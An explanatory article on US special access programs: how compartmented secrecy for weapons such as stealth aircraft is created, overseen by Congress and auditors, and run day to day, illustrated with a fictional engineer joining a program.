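# Special access programs and compartmented security in classified weapons development

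## What is a special access program?

A special access program (SAP) is a formal set of controls that the United States government applies to specific classified information when it considers the ordinary rules for protecting secrets too weak. The controls determine who may learn the information, where they may work on it and what they must sign first. Stealth aircraft are the best-known example. The Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025, developed the F-117 stealth fighter and the B-2 stealth bomber under such controls, and it still uses them for the weapons, technologies and operations it considers most sensitive.

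The word "program" is slightly misleading. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), the instruction for running them, defines a SAP as "a system of enhanced security measures", so the term refers to the protection around an aircraft, for example, rather than the aircraft itself. A SAP may cover some parts of an aircraft while others get only the ordinary protection for classified information. In conversation, and in much of the history, people also use the term for the project itself, and the context usually makes the meaning clear.

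### Levels, clearances and the need to know

The ordinary rules for classified information come from an executive order, which a later president can replace. Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, but presidents have set the policy more regularly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The order now in force, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), sets three levels based on the damage to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage, and must choose the lower level when in significant doubt.

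There is no fixed measure of "serious", and the Joint Security Commission noted in *Classification Management* (1994) that reasonable people differ over such estimates. The commission, a panel that reviewed defense and intelligence security after the Cold War, had found two military services and the Department of Energy working on the same technological application. One service ran it as a Top Secret special access program (SAP) that required protection by deadly force. The other ran it as a Secret SAP with little more than tight control over who saw it, and the Department of Energy treated it as plain Secret. The three managers knew of one another's programs and refused to agree on a common standard. The commission wanted to scrap the levels and classify information or leave it unclassified, but the 2009 order kept all three levels.

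An agency grants a security clearance after looking into a person's background and deciding to trust that person with secrets up to a given level. Under the White House order, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know before seeing classified information. A need-to-know is a finding that the person requires specific information to do an authorized government job. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarine propellers does not need to know Top Secret plans for an air campaign, and the officer who keeps those plans should refuse a request for them.

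The need-to-know test exists because investigators sometimes clear people who are spies or who become spies years later. It limits how much information such people can reach. In practice, though, the test is weak because the person holding the document usually applies it and has to decide on the spot whether to refuse a cleared colleague. By the 1980s many insiders had stopped relying on it. The Joint Security Commission described a perception that the regular system could not properly protect even Top Secret information because it had no provision for limiting which cleared people saw it.

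Overclassification encouraged the spread of special markings. The CIA's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (1976), an internal study of the agency's own practices, states, "Bad secrets devalue good ones." When officials stamp routine paper Secret, the stamp loses much of its meaning, and owners of real secrets look for further markings to set them apart. By the time of the study, the computer system of the agency's central reference service recognized some 1,400 combinations of document control markings.

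### Compartments on top of the levels

When information is in a compartment, the person who keeps its access list decides who needs to know it, rather than whoever holds the document. People who are not on the list may not see the information, whatever their clearance. Officials describe a person on the list as "read in", which means approved for the program, bound by its secrecy agreement and briefed on it. Information that has a classification level but no compartment is called "collateral".

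Compartments add controls to information at different classification levels, so the popular phrase "above Top Secret" is misleading. A SAP can hold information that is only Secret, and the extra controls often matter more than the classification level. The Joint Security Commission noted that Secret information inside an intelligence compartment got stronger protection than Top Secret information outside one. The CIA study had similarly found that a report from the agency's spying branch, marked Secret and carrying some of the tighter handling controls, was probably safer than the average Top Secret document.

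Under the White House order, a special access program (SAP) may be created only if a statute requires it or on a specific finding that the threat to the information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level are not enough to protect it. Only a handful of senior officials may create a program, and the number of people with access should be "reasonably small". Department of Defense programs are now organized as a tree. The department's instruction puts broad "umbrellas" at the top, compartments under them and sub-compartments below those, and it counts each of these as a SAP in its own right. Some exist only to organize the others and protect no secret of their own.

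Sensitive compartmented information (SCI), one of two systems easily confused with SAPs, covers intelligence sources, methods and analysis, and has its own compartments under the Director of National Intelligence. The Department of Defense's general manual on classified information, *DoD Information Security Program*, sorts that information into collateral, SCI and SAP. Roughly, spy satellite photographs fall under SCI, and the design of a new bomber's skin falls under a SAP. SCI compartments can be enormous, because a compartment is defined by having an access list, and the list need not be short. In July 1975, according to a declassified CIA paper, about 70,000 people held clearances for TALENT-KEYHOLE (TK), the system that protected pictures from spy planes and satellites. The Joint Security Commission counted more than 300 SCI compartments in 1994, down from more than 800, and over a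 hundred DoD SAPs, many with numerous compartments of their own. Those figures are three decades old, and outsiders cannot count programs whose existence is classified.

Restricted Data is the system for nuclear information, and it is based on a statute, while the others are based mainly on executive orders. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, Congress continued the wartime bomb project's rigid controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and gave the protected information this name. The category covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of their special materials and the reactors that power warships. A Restricted Data document still carries one of the three classification levels, but the Department of Energy's *A Classification Overview of Restricted Data (RD) and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* (2010) lists the main differences in how it is handled. Only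 the Department of Energy can first determine that information is Restricted Data or declassify it. Automatic declassification, which releases many ordinary secrets after a set number of years, does not apply. Nuclear information therefore falls under these controls because of its subject, while a SAP requires an official to decide that particular information needs one, and the agency must review that decision every year. The CIA study called the nuclear arrangement "perhaps the most successful security program in the government" and suggested it as a model for a law on intelligence secrets.

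Special access programs (SAPs) come in three kinds. Officials may admit that an acknowledged SAP exists, though its details stay classified. The existence of an unacknowledged SAP is secret from anyone without approval to know about it. A waived SAP is an unacknowledged one that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from the normal reports to Congress, although a few members and staff still learn of it. "Black program" is an informal name for any project whose existence or budget the government hides.

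### The theory of compartmentation

Compartments limit how many people know a secret, because anyone who knows it can give it away through treason or carelessness. Dividing the work also limits the damage a traitor can do, because someone who knows one part can betray only that part.

A hypothetical project shows how much this could help. Suppose 300 people are building an unmanned aircraft, and the work is divided into six compartments of 50 people each: the shape, the radar-absorbing coating, the engine, the sensors, the radio links and the plans for its use. Suppose also that each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spying for a foreign power during the project. The chance that a group of *n* people contains at least one spy is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

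| | No internal walls | Six compartments of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| People who could betray any given secret | 300 | 50 |
| What one spy can reach | everything | one compartment of six |
| Chance of at least one spy in the project | 26% | 26% |
| Chance that a given compartment's secrets leak | 26% | 5% |
| Chance that all six parts leak | 26% | about 1 in 74 million |

Compartments limit what a spy inside the project can learn, but they don't keep the spy out, as the third row shows. Someone in the engine group learns the thrust and fuel consumption, and can make a fair guess at weight and range from them, but never sees the recipe for the coating. One part may also be worth much less than a sixth of the whole, since a foreign engineer needs to know how the parts fit together. Similarly, the White House order lets officials classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if together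 they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone.

The bottom row of the table overstates the protection, however, because it assumes that each person has access to only one compartment. Some people need wider access, if only to make the engine fit the airframe. If ten of the 300 people have access to all six compartments (a chief designer, the program manager, some security and computer staff), the chance of losing everything rises to about 1 percent. That is far lower than the 26 percent without compartments, but about 700,000 times the figure in the bottom row, and nearly all of the risk comes from those ten people. A competent foreign intelligence service would also seek them out rather than pick targets at random.

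The Joint Security Commission thought the system's greatest weakness was that compartments did not identify the critical information inside them, so staff had to protect everything equally. One general compared this to using a hundred players to guard every blade of grass on a baseball field when four could have protected home plate.

Compartments also keep information from people who could have used it. Rampton, in *Secret CIA Study Said Secrecy Backfires*, quotes a 1977 CIA critique of compartments that blamed the surprise at Pearl Harbor in no small measure on the mishandling of compartmented intelligence. The United States was reading Japanese messages before the attack, but so few people were allowed to see the decrypts that the commanders in Hawaii did not regularly receive them. Intelligence is of little use until it reaches a commander, whereas fewer outsiders need information about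 an unfinished weapon. The weapon's own engineers can still lack something that a neighboring team already knows. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) limits access to the minimum number of people necessary, but it also allows people with a need-to-know to see similar information in other compartments, for the sake of collaboration and innovation. In the invented project, each such permission adds another person who can see into several compartments.

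### From wartime badges to black programs

The government restricted access to particular secrets long before it used the term "special access program." According to the CIA study, the War Department ordered its staff in 1912 to lock up, number and log papers on coastal defenses and to show them only to trusted employees whose work required it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, used badges to mark how much people could know. At Los Alamos, according to the Nuclear Museum, top scientists wore white badges, generally knew that the goal was a bomb and could attend lectures on the project's progress, while workers with red or blue badges learned only what their jobs required. In 1972, President Nixon's Executive Order 11652 provided a general legal basis for restricting other defense work by allowing special requirements for access to classified information. *What America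 Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) traces the special access program to DoD's implementation of that provision. A DoD regulation of the same year held that research should generally stay unclassified unless it produced an unusually significant breakthrough that other nations did not have. Stealth met that test, and from 1977 the research was a closely guarded secret, although Northrop's early work had been unclassified and the Air Force had even made it available to Northrop's competitor Lockheed. A later order, Executive Order 12065, added the condition that few people should need access, which a declassified CIA memorandum lists among its benchmarks for a new compartment. The programs still multiplied. During the 1980s, the Joint Security Commission found, agencies moved more and more information into compartments, arguing that the regular system could not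 enforce need-to-know, and that decade's black programs developed within those compartments.

Lockheed's Advanced Development Projects division, better known as the Skunk Works, built several of the aircraft in this history, from the U-2 spy plane of the 1950s to the F-117. Ben Rich, who ran the division while it developed the F-117, called the secrecy around that work "the tightest security lid since the atomic bomb" (quoted in Collier).

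## Who can create a special access program, and who must be told?

In 1988, when DoD first admitted that the F-117 existed, a military service could set up a SAP largely on its own authority. According to *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (Maroni, 1989), a briefing paper for Congress, an office needed written approval from either its service secretary or a deputy under secretary at the Pentagon. It also needed a rationale and arrangements for contracts, inspections and audits.

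Under Executive Order 13526, only six officials and their principal deputies can create a special access program: the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, and the secretaries of Defense, State, Energy and Homeland Security. Only the president can authorize anyone else. The Director of National Intelligence decides on programs about intelligence sources and methods, and the others must keep their own programs to "an absolute minimum". The order, issued in 2009, was still in effect in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives issued guidance under it (ISOO, 2026).

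Unless a statute requires the program, both parts of the order's test must be met. A secret under exceptional threat therefore does not qualify for a program if the normal criteria for deciding who gets access would protect it. The Department of Defense's 2024 policy directive words the second condition slightly more broadly, requiring that "collateral security requirements" be insufficient. On its face, that lets officials consider weaknesses in buildings or computer networks as well as in the vetting of people. Neither document defines "exceptional".

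### From proposal to program

Suppose an Air Force laboratory invents a coating that hides a drone's exhaust from infrared sensors, and its managers think the formula needs a SAP. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, the request goes to the "cognizant authority", the senior official who manages SAP protection for the Air Force's secrets. That official asks the DoD Special Access Program Central Office to open a project. The central office, whose director reports directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, numbers the project and places it under the Transitional Repository, an existing umbrella for secrets that do not yet have a permanent place.

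The Air Force then has 45 days to submit a plan. The plan must describe the secret in plain language, explain why collateral controls would not protect it, propose a classification level, and recommend whether the program should be acknowledged or unacknowledged. It must also state the conditions under which the program should end, when military commanders should learn of the coating, and whether allies should be told. If the Air Force wants a new umbrella or compartment, the cognizant authority must personally endorse the plan in writing.

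A working group reviews the plan. The central office's director chairs it, and the other voting members are the heads of the SAP offices in the military departments, the Joint Staff and several parts of the Secretary's staff. The department's lawyers, budget officials and independent cost analysts attend without a vote. Most of the people who decide whether a secret needs a SAP therefore run or oversee SAPs, though the General Counsel separately reviews any plan to create a new one. Disputes go to a more senior review group and then to an oversight committee under the Deputy Secretary, who also receives any dissenting views.

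The group may decide that the coating belongs in an existing SAP, needs a new one or does not qualify for one. If the group agrees, the central office's director can add the coating to an existing program or approve a routine new compartment. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary must approve a new umbrella or any SAP for information that is "new and novel". Under the rules, if nobody has reached a decision after 210 days, the project goes automatically to termination unless it has a waiver.

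Before an umbrella can be created, the central office must also notify the congressional defense committees in writing and wait 30 days. The department expects new umbrellas to be rare because it wants new secrets to go into the existing structure wherever they fit.

Under the executive order, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can create a SAP in the department, and under a federal statute, the department cannot start one until 30 days after Congress receives notice. The instruction treats every compartment and sub-compartment as a SAP, yet it allows the central office's director to approve routine ones. It mentions the 30-day wait only for umbrellas, and for smaller changes it requires notice to the committees but no waiting period. These rules are easy to reconcile only if "program" in the order and the statute means the umbrella rather than each compartment beneath it, and the statute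 does not define the term.

### Umbrellas, reviews and closure

The coating's place in the hierarchy matters because a person read in to an umbrella can normally see the compartments and sub-compartments below it, unless the central office's director makes an exception. The department's rule is to protect each secret at the lowest possible level, and a SAP that holds an actual secret may not have further sub-compartments beneath it. If the coating recipe has its own sub-compartment, people who work on a neighboring one do not automatically get access to the recipe.

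The department also sorts its SAPs by how widely it means to share them. "Joint Force Integration" SAPs are for capabilities that many commands will need to use together, and fairly junior officials may be allowed to approve access to them. "Strategic Enabler" SAPs are more restricted. Only a SAP central office or the program manager can approve access, and they cannot justify it by a person's potential to help neighboring programs.

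Each year, the officials who oversee SAPs review whether each one still needs its extra protection. The Deputy Secretary's oversight committee considers their recommendations and checks whether each waived program should stay waived. In the late 1980s, according to Maroni, most programs were also reviewed annually, but they ended automatically after five years unless officials re-established them. The 2024 instruction sets no such expiry date for established programs, and it describes removing umbrellas and compartments as rare. More often, an individual secret is removed from a compartment that continues to protect others.

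To close a compartment, the cognizant authority submits a proposal to the working group. Once the central office's director agrees, the authority prepares a plan for the contracts, property, computers and classified papers. Closing an umbrella requires the Deputy Secretary's approval. The SAP controls stay in place until the work is finished. The information may then move to collateral protection or another SAP, or the department may archive the program. An archived program's records keep their old controls and are restricted to a few central offices.

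### Why Congress wrote its own rules

Under Executive Order 13526, the National Security Advisor can ask for a briefing on any program, and the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) is entitled to access for oversight. But for extraordinarily sensitive programs, a department can restrict ISOO's access to the director alone. Congress has relied on a separate statute since 1987, when it was uneasy about how much money it was approving out of public view.

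The House Armed Services Committee calculated that spending on black programs grew eightfold between 1981 and 1986. There was no authoritative public total. Maroni reported press estimates of $5.5 billion for fiscal year 1981 and perhaps $24 billion to $35 billion requested for 1990, but warned that the estimates included some intelligence programs. Much of the increase came from the stealth bomber and the Advanced Cruise Missile, so the number of programs had not necessarily grown as fast as spending.

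Some members suspected that officials used SAPs to avoid purchasing rules or hide mismanagement. In 1985, a Pentagon commission on security had noted that this could happen but documented no real evidence that it had. In 1987, the Defense Investigative Service, which inspected security at defense contractors, gave Congress more concrete evidence from a review of 101 SAPs at 607 contractor facilities. According to the House committee, the agency found a "significant number" of programs that were illegitimate or unknown to the people who were supposed to police them. Inspectors had never visited a quarter of the contractors' SAP operations and had visited another quarter only once. A DoD official called the committee's account of illegitimate and unknown programs "completely wrong", but the department had acknowledged that its components were not following its policies consistently. The Secretary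 of Defense approved 40 of 42 recommendations from a panel that examined the problem.

The department opposed new legislation. Its officials argued that even a budget total could help a foreign government, because a sudden rise in spending on lasers, for instance, might reveal a breakthrough and show spies where to look. This argument is strongest for a program whose existence is secret and weaker for the stealth bomber, which the public already knew about. In 1986, the House committee's leaders from both parties had argued that 70 percent of the money under special access controls could be declassified without harm.

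Congress passed three sets of changes in the defense authorization act of December 1987. Representative Barbara Boxer's amendment required a report on all existing SAPs and then yearly notice of new ones. Senator Lowell Weicker's amendment added an annual account of each program's purpose, milestones and cost. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, obtained regular cost reports on the stealth bomber, the Advanced Cruise Missile and a planned Navy attack aircraft, and a statement that publishing their total costs would not harm national security.

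### What the law requires

Most of these duties became section 119 of *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the part of the United States Code that governs the military. By March 1 each year, the Secretary of Defense was to report the total budget request for SAPs and, for each program in the budget, a short description, its milestones, its cost in each past year and its projected cost over the next several years. A separate report on new programs, due by February 1, had to justify each one and identify existing programs with similar technology or missions. The committees could use this report to spot duplication that people inside the programs might be unable to see.

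The reports go to the "defense committees", which are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber and the two defense appropriations subcommittees. The original law let the Secretary report a change in a program's status up to 30 days after making it. In 1990, Congress required 14 days' notice before a change of classification or a public announcement, except in exceptional circumstances, and added the 30-day wait before a new SAP could start.

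The annual reports may no longer be required. According to an editorial note in the code, the requirement to submit them ended on December 31, 2021, under an earlier defense act. Unless Congress has restored it, the committees now depend on the notices for new programs and changes, the budget material they request and the department's willingness to keep reporting. The 2024 instruction still directs officials to contribute to SAP reports to Congress "as required". Congress has usually amended section 119 through the annual defense authorization acts. The latest, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill in early December 2026.

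Section 119 also contains the legal basis for waived programs. The Secretary may omit information from a report, case by case, if he decides that including it would harm national security. He must then give the information and his reasons to the chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2013) puts the number of members who may learn of a waived program at eight, two from each of the four full committees. The waiver applies to the contents of the yearly reports and the notices of reclassification. The waiver provision does not mention the 30-day rule for new programs, although the statute does not specify how much a notice under that rule must reveal.

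Slightly more than eight people now have access. The Department of Defense instruction gives the same access to the committees' staff directors and one security manager per committee, and it applies the same rules to the intelligence committees for programs within their jurisdiction. The table shows the access rules for the defense committees and the rest of Congress. Everyone listed there must meet the personnel security requirements and sign a secrecy agreement before receiving access.

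| | SAP without a waiver | Waived SAP |
|---|---|---|
| Chair and ranking member of a defense committee | Yes | Yes |
| Other members of the committee | Yes | Only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves |
| Committee staff | One professional staff member for each party | Staff directors and one security manager |
| Members outside the defense and intelligence committees | If the central office approves, after consulting committee leaders | Only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves |
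| A member's personal staff | No | No |

Members who have access to an umbrella also receive access to everything below it except waived sub-compartments. This is far broader access than under the practice Maroni described, in which the leaders of the four committees could see everything and most other members had to ask. In both periods the executive branch kept the final say over requests from outside the committees. The department's directive also forbids contractors to give SAP material to members of Congress or their staff without the central office director's approval.

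A department could avoid section 119 by restricting information in much the same way without calling the result a SAP. DoD has a milder set of such controls, called alternative compensatory control measures, which add need-to-know restrictions to classified information. Section 119a requires annual reports on programs that use them, with the same details of cost, milestones and justification, and the same 14 days' notice before a change in classification.

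### What the auditors found

Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined security at SAP contractors earlier in the 1980s and began a wider review of how DoD created and oversaw the programs in the spring of 1987. GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1988) found that DoD had no clear definition of a SAP and could not determine how many existed. No office knew about all of them, and the department had avoided keeping a complete list for security reasons. Maroni later gave GAO's figure as about 200 program approvals, some of which covered several projects. Officials had also applied the criteria inconsistently, often justifying a SAP by the program's sensitivity without showing that normal security was inadequate. The 2024 instruction requires every project plan to explain why normal security is inadequate, though the explanation may still be weak.

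The following year, Phillips and Sapp (1989), in *Special Access Programs*, examined about 30 acquisition programs, which develop and buy equipment, for GAO. They found that oversight had improved, with the number of DoD audit and inspection agencies reviewing SAPs rising from two to eight since 1978. But the Air Force and the Navy had not been sending the required annual reports on security and audits to the Pentagon official responsible for checking compliance. The auditors recommended that this official report violators to the Secretary at least once a year. DoD preferred to report "as needed", and GAO replied that the long pattern of missing reports showed this had worked poorly. GAO separately recommended that DoD organizations follow the rules. The agency's summary page for the audit, *Special Access Programs* (1989), lists that recommendation as implemented because the department had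 issued a revised directive. That is weak evidence of compliance, since the services had been ignoring an existing regulation.

By 1991 the House Armed Services Committee had concluded that the special access system was "now adversely affecting the national security it is intended to support" (quoted by FAS). GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) was more favorable, finding that DoD had established the programs properly, had centralized its oversight and was giving Congress adequate information. But it also found that the programs often did not strictly follow purchasing regulations, partly because it was unclear which ones applied, and that DoD monitored their contracting and record-keeping less well than those of other programs. The published version is a short summary of a classified report, so outsiders cannot check which programs GAO examined or what it counted as adequate.

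FAS judged in 2013 that the administration of SAPs had become more standardized and less improvised, but that it was impossible to tell whether the programs were more successful. DoD considered its 1997 instruction on managing SAPs too sensitive to release, but published the 2013 replacement and the 2024 version.

### Who inspects the contractors?

Companies do much of the work on SAPs, and the government must check that they protect the secrets. Before 1965 each military service inspected its own contractors, so a company working for several services could face different rules from each. DoD then gave the job to one organization, according to GAO's *Information Security* (1986), but let the services keep inspecting contractors on certain SAPs because these programs were few and especially sensitive. Their contracts became known as carve-out contracts because officials had carved them out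 of the normal inspection system.

The exception grew quickly, from 63 carve-out contracts in 1971 to 1,061 in 1987, according to Defense Investigative Service counts reported by Phillips and Sapp. GAO had estimated in 1983 that there were probably several thousand, and the gap between those figures suggests that nobody had a reliable count. The Army handed its inspections to the Defense Investigative Service in 1987, but the Air Force and the Navy mostly kept theirs, against the advice of two review panels.

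After its auditors visited 40 contractors in 1982, GAO had asked DoD to let the Service inspect these contracts. The department refused, arguing that the Service lacked the staff, that a program's own security officer understood the program better than a visiting inspector would, and that admitting inspectors would mean more people knew the secret. The last reason follows from the purpose of a compartment, but its strength depends on how many inspectors need access, and by the late 1980s the inspection and audit agencies had small groups of specially cleared staff for this work.

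In 1986 GAO examined a major SAP at Lockheed's plant in Burbank, California, where about 40,000 Secret and Top Secret items were under document control. A full inventory found 1,460 discrepancies. Lockheed had resolved 224 of the first 235 it investigated, mostly by finding the document or proof of what had happened to it. It concluded that employees had accidentally destroyed another seven documents, and it could not find the remaining four. GAO also found that employees had signed forms certifying that they had seen documents destroyed when those documents still existed. Some documents had never been entered in the control system, so they could have disappeared without anyone noticing.

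Lockheed's ordinary classified programs had a similar document control system, which appeared to work. The Defense Investigative Service inspected those programs twice a year, and staff told GAO they took an inventory before each visit. GAO thought the inspections might explain the difference between these programs and the SAP, though it had tested the ordinary system only briefly and did not know whether Lockheed was typical. The SAP had also started document control late, because DoD had not required it on such programs at Lockheed before 1980. Neither DoD nor Lockheed knew of any missing document that had reached an unauthorized person.

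DoD is now moving in the opposite direction from GAO's advice. The DoD instruction phases out SAP contractor oversight by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the successor to the Defense Investigative Service, by July 2029. Each cognizant authority must choose another security office to inspect its contractors. The new inspectors may know the programs better, and fewer outsiders will need access, but the official responsible for a program's security will also choose who inspects it.

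The replacement inspections must at least match the standards and frequency of the ordinary industrial security rules. DoD had tried a similar safeguard before the Lockheed audit. After GAO's 1983 report, it required components with carve-out contracts to do their own inspections twice a year. The program office at Burbank had a permanent security representative inside the plant but did not make the periodic inspections of the document system.

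## How is a program kept secret from day to day?

Once officials have approved a program, its security officers follow the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), which is public and binding on both government offices and contractors. Suppose the coating that hides a drone's exhaust now has its own Top Secret SAP. The company that makes the coating wants help from Karen Holt, a fictional materials engineer who already has a Top Secret clearance.

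### Joining the program

Holt cannot apply for access, and if the program is unacknowledged, she should not even know it exists. Someone already read into the program must nominate her on a program access request, which explains what she would do and why the work requires access. She must be a U.S. citizen, though she may hold a second citizenship, and her company's contract must authorize SAP access. She must also be enrolled in continuous vetting, in which the government keeps checking cleared people's records instead of waiting years for a new investigation. If she falls short on clearance, vetting or contract, the person nominating her can submit a "letter of compelling need", arguing that she has skills the program cannot get from anyone else.

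Holt also fills in a pre-screening questionnaire. She has to explain every "yes" answer, since each points to something that might count against her, such as a close tie to a foreign citizen. A vetting official checks the package and can ask for a closer look but cannot turn her down. The government manager responsible for the program judges whether she needs to know. The program's security officer then makes a recommendation, after consulting intelligence and counterintelligence staff if Holt answered "yes" to anything. A government employee called the access approval authority decides.

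The officials rely on the background investigation done for her clearance, rather than running a new one, and ask whether she suits this particular program. They also establish her need-to-know in writing before she sees any program documents.

Even then, Holt may not get access, because some programs have a fixed number of billets, which are access slots tied to particular posts. If the coating program has 40 billets and all of them are full, her manager must wait for a vacancy or persuade the program's central office to add a billet. Security and computer staff count toward the limit. A person takes up one billet for each job on the program, so an engineer who also works on it as a reserve officer takes up two. Billets are optional, but managers in programs that use them must choose between people who could all plausibly claim to need access.

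Before the briefing, Holt signs an indoctrination agreement, an enforceable contract with the United States government. If she refuses, she gets no access. She must therefore agree to keep the information secret before she learns what it is. The briefing concentrates on security, covering which facts the program protects (the manual calls them "critical program information") and how she must handle them.

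### Staying in and leaving

Holt must now give 30 days' notice of a holiday abroad, with her destination, means of travel and passport number, and contact her security officer within five business days of returning. Business trips need 14 business days' notice. A visit to a foreign embassy in Washington counts as foreign travel. She must report suspicious foreign contacts immediately. Once a year, she must repeat her security training and either confirm her questionnaire answers or complete a new form. She may also have to take a polygraph, and refusing one suspends her access at once.

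The Department of Defense also expects its security officers to look at travel reports together, because this can reveal patterns that no single report would show.

Holt loses access when she no longer needs it. An absence of more than 180 days, including parental or medical leave, normally ends it too. At her debriefing she returns any program material and identifies every safe she could open. The security officer explains what she may put on her résumé and how to get a review before she publishes anything. She then signs an acknowledgment, but her duty of silence under the original agreement continues unless the government tells her in writing that it has ended.

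If someone leaving the program won't sign the debriefing form, the officer debriefs them aloud in front of a witness, and the officer and witness record the refusal. If nobody can find the person within 30 days, the officer completes the form without them. In either case, they must still keep the program secret, because that obligation comes from the agreement they signed when they were given access.

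People who lose access at a debriefing still know the secret, so a limit on billets does not limit how many people know it. If the coating program always has 40 people and replaces ten of them every year, 140 people will have been read in after ten years. A hundred of them no longer attend the yearly training or report their holidays to the program, although some of what they remember may still be worth stealing.

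### Buildings, devices and networks

While Holt is in the program, she must be in an approved place, normally a SAP facility (SAPF), to discuss, read, store or manufacture anything that reveals the secret. Aircraft and other weapons have to be tested and used outdoors, which the Department of Defense allows with special procedures to keep outsiders from learning about the protected parts.

An accrediting official approves the building plans and inspects the finished facility before anyone uses it. Builders or security staff photograph the construction so that later inspectors can see how the facility was built. A specialist considers whether equipment inside gives off stray electronic signals that someone outside could pick up. Officials inspect the facility again at least every three years. When staff leave it empty, they set an alarm and secure the door with an approved combination lock.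 Small facilities can rely on everyone knowing everyone else, but those with more than about 25 people usually need badges.

Several programs can share a facility. If some occupants lack access to one of them, that program needs a separate compartmented area inside, so Holt may be free to move around the rest of the building but unable to enter the next room. Some approved areas are only for discussion and computer work, and program material may not be stored there. The most restricted type can be used for SAP work for no more than 40 hours a month, and its approval expires after a year.

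Holt leaves her phone outside because the rules generally ban unclassified portable devices that store, record or transmit information. She may still wear a step counter that has no camera, microphone, cellular link or Wi-Fi, and carry her car key. If she has diabetes, officials can approve the glucose sensor on her arm but exclude the smartphone that displays its readings. Each facility also has procedures for searching bags and vehicles at entrances and exits, to deter people from bringing in banned items or carrying out classified ones.

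In an emergency, paramedics and police may enter without clearances, accompanied by someone from the program if practical. Security staff interview them afterward about what they saw and may review recordings from police body cameras.

Holt can use only computers and telephones that officials have approved for both the classification level and the particular program, so an ordinary Top Secret network may not qualify. The department prefers to send SAP information over an approved electronic link rather than by courier or mail. Administrators must suspend any Top Secret network account that goes unused for a set period, which can be no longer than three months.

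### Documents, couriers and visitors

Holt consults a security classification guide to decide what she may write in an unclassified email. The Department of Defense uses one guide for all its SAPs, another for each umbrella, and a detailed annex for each compartment or sub-compartment that holds an actual secret. The annex for the coating might classify the recipe as Top Secret and the coating's heat resistance as Secret, but leave the drone's wingspan unclassified. The general guide covers administrative facts, such as the numbers of people and programs, which each office could otherwise treat differently.

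If Holt prints a Top Secret report about the coating, an accountability officer records its control number, copy number, page count and custodian. A separate sheet lists everyone who has had access to the report. Once a year, the person in charge of the records and a second person look at every accountable item to confirm its location and page count. The second person must be read in but cannot be the item's custodian or one of the custodian's supervisors. Two people must destroy the report together and sign a certificate immediately afterward. These rules apply to Secret SAP documents only if the program's central office orders it.

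Files on an approved computer system do not have to be entered in the accountability system. The annual inventory therefore tests how well the program looks after paper, storage media and equipment. It is a much weaker check on the files, whose protection depends on the network and its access controls.

Carrying a Top Secret document normally takes two couriers, while a Secret document takes only one. Couriers should normally be read into the program, and they need permission to use public transport or a ride-share service. With approval, staff can send Secret material by registered mail within the contiguous United States. Packages sent by approved contract carrier leave only from Monday to Thursday, so that none sits in a depot over the weekend, and the sender must not tell an express delivery company that the contents are classified.

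Some papers contain no SAP information but would help an outsider connect things that officials want to keep separate. A list of visitors to Holt's laboratory might do this. Officials can mark such papers, even unclassified ones, "Handle Via Special Access Channels Only", which limits them to people who have access to at least one SAP and need the information. According to the manual, the marking "impedes interagency collaboration", and the department's SAP central office may remove it for that reason.

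Visitors go through a similar check. The host looks up their access in a central database before any discussion begins. People without access need escorts, and some facilities use a rotating light to warn staff that an outsider is present. The visitor log records each person's name, citizenship, sponsor, purpose and organization, and visitors may not enter "self" as their organization.

### Hiding that a program exists

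Outsiders can see a guarded building, a stream of couriers or a company suddenly hiring materials engineers. An unacknowledged program has to keep them from using such clues to infer that it exists.

Names are the simplest tool. A nickname is usually a pair of unclassified words chosen to reveal nothing, as with Have Blue, the test aircraft that preceded the F-117. A code word is normally a single word with a classified meaning. Under the manual, a program's name and its short identifier carry at most a "controlled unclassified" marking, which restricts a document without classifying it. An accounts clerk can therefore process Holt's travel claim for an invented program called Copper Lantern without learning that it concerns a coating. The clerk will still see where Holt goes and how often, so the name no longer hides much if every trip is to the same drone test range.

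A standard contract form tells a contractor which security rules apply. The Department of Defense wants this form to be unclassified where possible, with the SAPs listed in a separate classified addendum. Before a possible supplier is read in, the main contractor may talk to it only in general terms, without identifying the government agency or the scope of the work. A chemical company could discuss heat-resistant pigments this way without knowing about the drone.

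Smaller clues can also expose a program. If the address on an envelope would connect a company to a program, security officers arrange an alternative. Government visitors have to consider whether an identity card would reveal their employer. Holt's security officer checks award nominations and performance reviews before they leave the program. A senior office can approve exceptions to the normal classification markings, presumably because a conspicuous stamp can attract unwanted attention.

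Cover goes further by giving outsiders a false explanation. The public manual has no rules for writing cover stories, so the best evidence comes from older programs, including the CIA's spy planes and the F-117. A cover story generally has to account for what people can see. Neighbors of the coating plant might hear that it makes industrial ceramics, which would explain the kilns, chemicals and trucks. But they may become curious if the firm has no customers and never ships any ceramics. A durable cover therefore needs some real activity, and everyone who might be questioned has to give the same answer.

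An accident can destroy a cover story in minutes. If a secret drone crashes on a farm, strangers may photograph the wreckage before the Air Force arrives. SAP equipment in use or being tested must therefore have a plan for recovering or destroying it after a loss, and the plan must address the release of pictures and video.

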